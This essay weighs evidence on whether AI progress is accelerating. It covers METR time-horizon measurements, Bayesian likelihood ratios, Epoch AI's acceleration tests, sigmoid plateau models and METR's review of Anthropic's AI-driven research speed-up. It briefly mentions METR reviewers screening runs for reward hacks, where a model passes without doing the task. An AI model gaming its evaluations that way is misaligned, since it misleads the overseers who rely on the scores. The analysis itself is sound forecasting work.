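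| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% for the four-month rate | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 13% | 58% |
| 1.8 | 17% | 64% |
| 3.6 | 29% | 78% |

Someone who thought the four-month rate improbable before the release should still think so after it, even on the most generous figure. Their starting odds, which should come largely from base rates, matter more than the release.

Results for newer models on this measure are even weaker evidence. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the four-month doubling rate predicts about 57 hours by November 2026, and the seven-month rate predicts about 29. Both are above the limit of what METR can reliably measure, so in either case it could confidently report only "more than 16 hours". With the same wide error range, that result has a 97% chance under the faster rate and an 82% chance under the slower one, a ratio of about 1.2. As models move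 further past that limit, the ratio approaches 1 regardless of how fast progress is.

### A fast doubling time is not the fast scenario

All of this concerns how quickly horizons double. They could double every four months for years without the feedback loop that the fast scenario depends on.

Whether a release continues the trend also depends on when the trend is taken to start. METR's January update gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Opus 4.6 came about 182 days after GPT-5. At the 89-day rate, which METR published a few weeks before it measured Opus 4.6, extrapolating from GPT-5's 3 hours gives 12.4 hours. Opus 4.6's result was almost exactly what the most recent trend predicted, even though it looked like a leap. Someone who already accepted that trend should therefore have learned nothing from the release about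 a self-reinforcing speed-up.

The recent rate also has an ordinary explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once the share is large, growth in the training has to slow. The author therefore expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, but still thought AGI within a few years was quite likely, because even temporary rapid growth brings models closer to being useful in research.

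A release that bears on the fast scenario through the doubling time will change the probability of the scenario less than it changes the probability of a given doubling time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives the fast scenario a 30% chance if horizons double every four months and 10% if they double every seven, and considers both rates equally likely. Her overall probability for the scenario is 20%. A likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of the faster rate raises the probability of that rate from 50% to 64%, but raises the probability of the fast scenario only from 20% to 23%. A ratio of 3.6 would raise the scenario to 26%.

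A doubling time that keeps shrinking would favour the fast scenario more directly. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* examined the setting that controls this in the AI Futures Project's model. With the settings chosen to reproduce a 2027 takeoff, each doubling is 0.85 times as hard as the one before, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. If the difficulty stays constant instead, superintelligence arrives in November 2034.

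A single release can hardly distinguish these futures, even though they put the arrival of superintelligence seven years apart. As a simplified example, suppose the first doubling after GPT-5 takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, six months contain 1.5 doublings, and the predicted time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 8.5 hours. If each later doubling takes 85% as long as the one before, six months contain 1.59 doublings, and the prediction is 9 hours. METR measured 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours, so the result is only 1.05 to 1.1 times as likely under shrinking doubling times as under constant ones.

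Even combined, results from many models do little to distinguish steady from accelerating progress. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2: steady exponential growth, two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. They fit the past data about equally well. On average, the steady curve reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, while one of the accelerating curves reached it in December 2029. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the initial estimate of that date. A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would fit the older models badly. The analyst added those models and found that the results changed little, although none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the data well.

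A release can greatly change a forecast of AI's time horizon while barely changing the odds that AI research will soon be automated. Planned Obsolescence recounts that in mid-January its author predicted a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The record was then about five hours. Within six weeks it was 12, which used up more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She had also put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year at 10%. Other forecasters had told her that this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. She did say that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that would rule out such automation soon.

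### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

The likelihood ratios for several releases can be multiplied only if the releases are independent, meaning that under each hypothesis the result of one gives no hint about the next. AI releases are far from independent, because successive models often share a base model, companies copy each other's training methods, and METR gives all the models the same tasks. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the ratios for three strong releases, at 1.8 each, to get 5.8, which would raise a 10% probability to 39%.

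Changes to the shared test have already shifted many models' results at once. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Two months earlier, its switch to a larger set of tasks had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Both revisions altered the apparent slope of progress, although the models were the same. A similar error may remain, because METR has human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, the test overstates the horizons of all strong models.

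Shared measurement error greatly reduces how far several releases should move the odds. Suppose three companies had each released a model in February 2026, and METR had measured all three at 12 hours, with the wide error range used above. If half of the error (measured as variance) is common to all three, their combined ratio is 2.4, compared with 5.8 if the errors were independent, and a 10% probability rises to 21%. Even with a hundred such models, the ratio would be only about 3.2, because adding models averages out only the errors specific to each one.

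Consecutive comparisons also share a model, so an error in measuring that model affects both. If METR overestimated Opus 4.6, the gain since GPT-5 looks too big and the next model's gain looks too small. Someone who counts the first gain as evidence of acceleration but dismisses the second as noise lets the error count only in favor of acceleration.

Shared causes matter as much as shared errors. If companies have all found that more reinforcement learning makes models better at programming, they will all release strong models for a while. The first such release might shift an observer towards a faster doubling time. By the fourth, the observer should expect strong releases under either hypothesis, so another one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For each new model, the observer should compare how likely it was under each hypothesis *given the models already seen*, then multiply the resulting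 ratios. These ratios are usually much smaller than the ratio for the same model considered alone.

### What a weak or late release must do

If a strong release would raise your estimate of the probability of a fast scenario, a weak release has to lower it. This follows from a rule called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, under which today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If every possible outcome would raise your estimate, it should already have been higher.

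The rule determines how much the probability should change, as well as in which direction. Suppose the fast scenario has a 20% probability, and the chance of a strong model being released by the end of the quarter is 95% if the scenario is true and 80% if it isn't.

| Outcome | Chance of this outcome | Probability of the fast scenario afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model by the deadline | 83% | 23% |
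| Weak model, or none | 17% | 6% |

The weighted average, 0.83 × 23% + 0.17 × 6%, is again 20%. Because almost everyone expected a strong model, its arrival adds only three percentage points, while a failure would subtract fourteen. An observer with these beliefs would raise the odds slightly after each strong release, and one bad quarter could cancel several of those increases.

A delay is also evidence. If the fast scenario requires a certain ability by September and nothing has appeared by October, the scenario's probability should fall in proportion to how firmly it required that ability. The drop should be smaller because a company may have the ability in a model it hasn't released. But the company's silence is evidence of hidden progress only if silence was more likely under the fast scenario than under trend continuation.

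### Should foreseeable progress change anyone's mind?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that each new frontier model made many people more worried about AI, although they could have predicted that such models would come. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argued that people's estimates should already account for the progress they expect. He was writing about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to any forecast.

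In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If the model turns out as she expected, she should move from 42% to 50%. If she moves from 10% to 50% instead, she had failed to account for an outcome she considered likely.

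It can be reasonable to expect to change your mind in a particular direction. In this example, she is 80% sure that her estimate will rise, which is consistent as long as she doesn't expect it to rise on average. But there is a limit to how likely a large rise can be. If a person's probability is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will later be *x* times as high, then *p* must be at least *q* × *xp*, because *p* is the average of all its possible later values. So *q* can be at most 1/*x*. For example, a person should give at most a 50% chance to their probability doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its growing tenfold.

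This offers a check on reactions to a release. If an observer goes from 10% to 40% on the fast scenario, she should have thought beforehand that her estimate had at most a 25% chance of ever rising that far. If she also thought a model this good was more likely than not to appear by now, and the model alone persuaded her, her earlier estimate should have been at least 20% rather than 10%.

For the second possibility, Carlsmith argues that people should admit the mistake and change their minds. He had done so himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, the two figures implied about 92% confidence that such AI would turn out safe. When he imagined facing such machines, he did not expect to feel that confident, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.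 When he tried the new language models of early 2023, part of him was surprised, although he had long expected rapid improvement in the abstract.

A large change of mind after a release can therefore be justified even when the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The model supplies little new information, but using it can make an observer take seriously an argument she had accepted only in words. She is then correcting her prior, so she can't offer the release to others as strong evidence, because someone who already took the forecast seriously has no such mistake to correct. The next release of the same kind shouldn't move her as much, because she has already corrected the mistake. If similar releases keep moving her that far in the same direction, her forecasts are biased, and she should adjust the next one before the model comes out.

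Close contact with AI can also mislead people. Carlsmith compares this to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger knows that the danger will seem greater on board, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate of the chance of a crash in advance. He still mostly trusts his later self, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement.

His readers raised a harder problem, which is that "foreseeable" is easier to apply in hindsight. One recalled that around 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. Extended to 2025, that trend implied training runs costing about a trillion dollars, so some people reasonably concluded that progress would soon hit a wall. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, and progress continued. Someone paying close attention could therefore have expected a slowdown and learned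 something new from later models. Before accusing people of ignoring the obvious, one has to check what the evidence supported at the time.

Another reader applied the same mathematics to people whose opinion swings with each release. A consistent observer at 20% can expect at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and once there, at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, which is less than half a percent. Many people's views of AI swing more often than that. Carlsmith passes on a suggestion from the researcher Katja Grace that this may happen because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and which part changes from day to day.

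## Have measured capabilities sped up?

Test results show fairly clearly that since 2024, AI has been improving at programming and mathematics between one and a half and three times as fast as before. The results do not establish the exact rate, whether the speed-up extends to work that is hard to check, or whether the rate is still rising. The last question matters most for the fast scenario, because a self-reinforcing speed-up would keep increasing the rate, while a trend break, meaning a single lasting change of slope, could be followed by steady progress at the new, higher rate.

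### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure after METR found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it.

When several professionals complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For attempts of one hour and four hours, that is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5, so one very slow attempt has less influence. METR then has the AI attempt each task six times with the same instructions the professionals had, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for reward hacks, runs where the model passed without doing the task as intended.

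Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human in minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

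*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, alongside METR's original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, with α at about 4.01 and β at about 0.565.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because two numbers determine the whole curve. A lead researcher on METR's original paper warns that a model can get better at very hard tasks and still have a *shorter* 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. This is a weakness in any forecast that relies on the 80% horizon, including AI 2027's.

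### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, there were signs of a faster rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He considered this only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and he had thought a larger jump, to a horizon of about eight hours, was possible by August.

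In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to its larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out the rest because companies had withdrawn some, others would have needed major changes to their software tools, and some had been far from the frontier. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

By the spring, this set of tasks had also become too easy to measure the best models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. It judged the model "roughly on-trend", based partly on information from Anthropic.

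On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, some open-ended tasks, and a second index, the MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

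| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, November 2026, as reported by Faisal | Up to late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

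Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give four months as the doubling time found in the original chart. The original estimate was seven months, and the four-month figure came later. This error hides most of the change, because going from seven months to 3.6 nearly doubles the rate of progress. The difference between 4.3 months and 3.6 is much smaller and compares estimates based on different tasks, so it is weak evidence of any further speed-up during 2026.

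The change since 2025 makes forecasts much earlier. On METR's original trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in the spring of 2027.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Noise can make the doubling time look shorter over recent years even if the slope of the underlying trend has not changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared how well different curves would have predicted later models.

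The test used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

- one straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that could bend once, at a date chosen by the fitting procedure
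- five smooth curves that steepen over time, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a finite date

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they predicted later results. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's error over the next six months. It then added one more model, refitted the curve and repeated the process up to the present, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and when it dropped single models.

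On three of the four measures, the single straight line predicted badly and the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, one straight line fit best throughout.

This is the strongest evidence for a trend break in 2024, but it does not show that written reasoning caused the break, because in the same few months companies also began using far more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power to answer each question. The three positive results are also not independent, since all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

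The test also doesn't settle whether progress is still accelerating. The winning pair of lines describes one change of slope and then steady progress, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures. On METR's logarithmic scale, a straight line already means exponential growth, so a steepening curve means growth faster than exponential. The METR researcher notes that one setting controlling this difference in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The main evidence for a second speed-up, after October 2025, comes from Anthropic's internal AECI and, as Mowshowitz points out, depends on including unreleased models.

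### The case for a plateau

The opposite view is that progress is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. A sigmoid rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out. Its steepest point, the inflection, is halfway to its ceiling. The paper's fit puts the inflection at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

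Models released since then rule this curve out. The record horizons on either side of the inflection were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve reached half its ceiling between those two values, the ceiling is 3 to 3.7 hours. METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's estimate from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it between 4 and 4.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence gives the lower end of its margin of error as 5.3 hours, which is still above the adjusted ceiling.

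The fitting method helps explain the failure. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves. An error of ten minutes then counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for a model with a horizon of two hours, and the few models from 2025 largely determine the curve's shape. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues calculated both errors on the data they had used for fitting, and using the horizons themselves, which only the sigmoid had been fitted to. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR had already given a more general reason to avoid fitting sigmoids, which is that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can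 produce very different ceilings.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two things, the ability of the underlying language model and a boost from reasoning training, each of which follows its own sigmoid:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fitted curve for base ability passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and the curve for the reasoning boost was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as gains from base ability were slowing, so the two together looked like an unbroken exponential. The model's forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

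Under the formula, the horizon can grow by less than a factor of four after the June 2026 inflection. Reasoning is then at half its maximum, so it can at most double the horizon, and base ability is already past halfway, so it can add less than another doubling. If GPT-5's original horizon had grown at the seven-month rate, it would have been just under 7 hours in July 2026, which puts the ceiling below about 27 hours, or 35 hours on METR's January 2026 scale. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a 40-hour working week exceeds that limit within three months of the predicted slowdown. This is strong evidence against the model but does not quite refute it, because the margin is small and the human times for the longest tasks in the November update are estimates.

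A supporter could answer that another breakthrough has arrived and added a third sigmoid. Ge and colleagues expect progress to plateau only if breakthroughs stop, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But if every new burst of growth can be credited to a new breakthrough, horizon data alone can't refute the hypothesis. It becomes a forecast of how often breakthroughs will come, which can't be determined from METR's chart.

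### Errors in the human times

Every point on METR's chart depends on how long people take to do the tasks, and those times are less certain than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no valid human time, only an expert's estimate. They also found that repeated attempts by one AI at the same task add less information than they appear to, because the results usually match. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

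Nguyen and Fithian mainly criticize the shape of METR's curve. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 26 AIs. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. Their model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 of their scores.

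This changes the estimates most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases by more than METR's margin of error, but it affects the trend much less. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they shifted and stretched the scale to match METR's, the results were almost identical to METR's original estimates. Shifting and stretching a whole scale can't create a bend that wasn't there, so the recent steepening is not simply a result of the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in that set. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement.

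*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on November 29, examines how METR's results change if its figures for how long tasks take people are wrong. METR treats these times as exact. It also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. An error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people moved horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

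The two results are compatible, because a doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is 2.3 times as long, and the doubling time is unchanged. Errors in task times would change it only if they differed between long and short tasks. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related concern that errors in the estimated times for long tasks could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

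How much this error matters depends on the length of the period. Suppose horizons appear to double every 131 days, and the error affects only the newest model, at the end of the period.

| Recorded times for long tasks | True doubling time, measured over one year | True doubling time, measured over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 131 days | 131 days |
| Twice as long as they should be | 204 days | 149 days |
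| Half as long as they should be | 96 days | 117 days |

If the lengths of the long tasks were overestimated by a factor of two, the old doubling time of nearly seven months would appear to be little more than four months when measured over one year. Over three years, the same error would leave most of the speed-up intact. This is a good reason to believe that the trend has been faster since 2023 or 2024, and to distrust claims that it changed again within the last few months.

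### Work that is hard to check

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score, and companies can train their models with the same kind of scoring. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may show no acceleration because its tight limits on attempts and tools are unlike the conditions companies have recently trained for. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a test for acceleration could have missed a real change in slope.

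In its November update, METR tried to measure judgment more directly. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two grades on a coarse scale show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

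A field with low scores may still be progressing quickly. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. For example, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At one doubling every four months, that puts them roughly two years behind.

AI companies' records of their own work pose a stronger challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those records with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam extrapolated from ECI scores for the best model in September. It reports gaps of 133-fold for OpenAI and 177-fold for Google, which imply real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

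Some of this gap may have little to do with ability. If more than a fifth of the requests in a workplace, whatever their length, are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can reach 80% success. Naam's finding about growth is therefore more relevant than the size of the gap. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the acceleration since 2024 will turn out to be partly specific to tasks with clear right answers. So far the finding rests on four months of data from one company, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

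## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Test scores can show that progress has sped up, but a new training method, more chips or more staff could each cause that. In the fast scenario, progress speeds up because AI does a growing share of AI research, so each model arrives sooner than it otherwise would and then helps build the next one. Under trend continuation, there is no such loop. Evidence from inside the companies is therefore more useful than a new release's test scores for telling the two hypotheses apart.

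By late 2026, the two predictions also differed enough to compare. AI 2027 predicts that software research will be 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year, which makes the overall pace ½ × 1.9 + ½ × 1 = 1.45 times the old rate. Trend continuation predicts that the pace will stay at the old rate.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. That happened without AI's help, so a faster pace alone would not show that AI is speeding up its own development. To support the fast scenario, evidence must show that progress has sped up again since then and that AI is the reason.

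### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on both points comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Until then, the public had depended mainly on the companies' own accounts, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out.

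METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published support is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

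That interval covers only statistical error. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the higher figure could still be right.

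METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster. It guessed that AI caused most of the *current* acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this finding significant despite the gaps in the evidence.

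The gaps are widest about the cause. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% on the word of people who saw the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. One of those researchers, whom dprkay quotes from the report, favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but the explanation itself is redacted.

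The published numbers are good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but almost no evidence about why. Suppose we treat METR's full range, from 1.1 to 2.9, as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1.9 is then about 16 times as likely with a true pace of 1.45, as AI 2027 predicts, as with a pace of 1. The all-developer estimate of 1.4 is only 2.5 times as likely. But if an ordinary trend break had raised the pace to 1.45, both estimates would be exactly as likely as they are under AI 2027's explanation.

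Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

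The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration.

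### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, estimated how much more in three steps.

The first step is to separate algorithms from hardware, because AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. If each contributes half of normal progress, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

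Next, she separates researchers from their experiments. Testing an idea takes computing power as well as labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power. With equal weights:

algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

With no extra experiment compute, doubling algorithmic progress takes 2², or 4, times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3², or 9, times as much, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

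The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first will not be enough to keep it doubled some months later. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

The second step is the least reliable because nobody knows the right weights. The table shows the labour uplift needed to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

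| Weight of labour in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times |

Cotra found support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. Self-reports of this kind have a poor record. A forum user, wunan, shared an earlier set from Anthropic, with a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, and a commenter rejected it because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another of the company's staff surveys and gave it little weight because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, their framing could have influenced the answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no.

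The growth in reported uplift may be more informative than its level. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April and about 12 in the autumn. If people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the true uplift has roughly tripled too. But the two figures may come from different groups of staff answering different questions, and enthusiasm for a new model could make people exaggerate more.

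A tenfold uplift is also hard to reach because the work AI can't speed up limits the total gain. If tasks AI can't help with took up a fifth of a researcher's time before AI, the researcher can become at most five times as productive, however much AI speeds up the rest. For a tenfold uplift, AI must speed up more than nine-tenths of the job, including reading, discussion and deciding what to try. Kwa's estimate from merged code, an uplift of more than two in the second quarter, is only a lower limit, so it is consistent with a wide range of uplifts.

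### How far ahead of AI 2027?

Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up from METR's figures. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. An acceleration of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives 0.72, or a 1.72-fold speed-up.

In the scenario, overall progress runs at 1.45 times the normal rate at the end of 2026 and 2.5 times in March 2027, when algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. By interpolation, the scenario reaches 1.72 times the normal rate in late January 2027, between two and three months after the forecasters wrote. The forecasters themselves calculate a lead of five months. Either way, whether progress is ahead of or behind the scenario depends on which of METR's estimates is used and how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI.

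| METR's estimate of the acceleration | Speed-up due to AI if its share is 50% | Speed-up due to AI if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

With the main estimate and a share of only 50%, events are almost exactly on the scenario's schedule. With the all-developer estimate and a share of 80%, they are several months behind, because the scenario passed 1.25 in early 2026. "Five months ahead" is the result in just one cell of this table, though METR considered that cell the most likely.

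It also surprised the people who calculated it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, the one with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more in November. Others had expected less still: Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (Mowshowitz was not surprised himself, and pointed out that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.)

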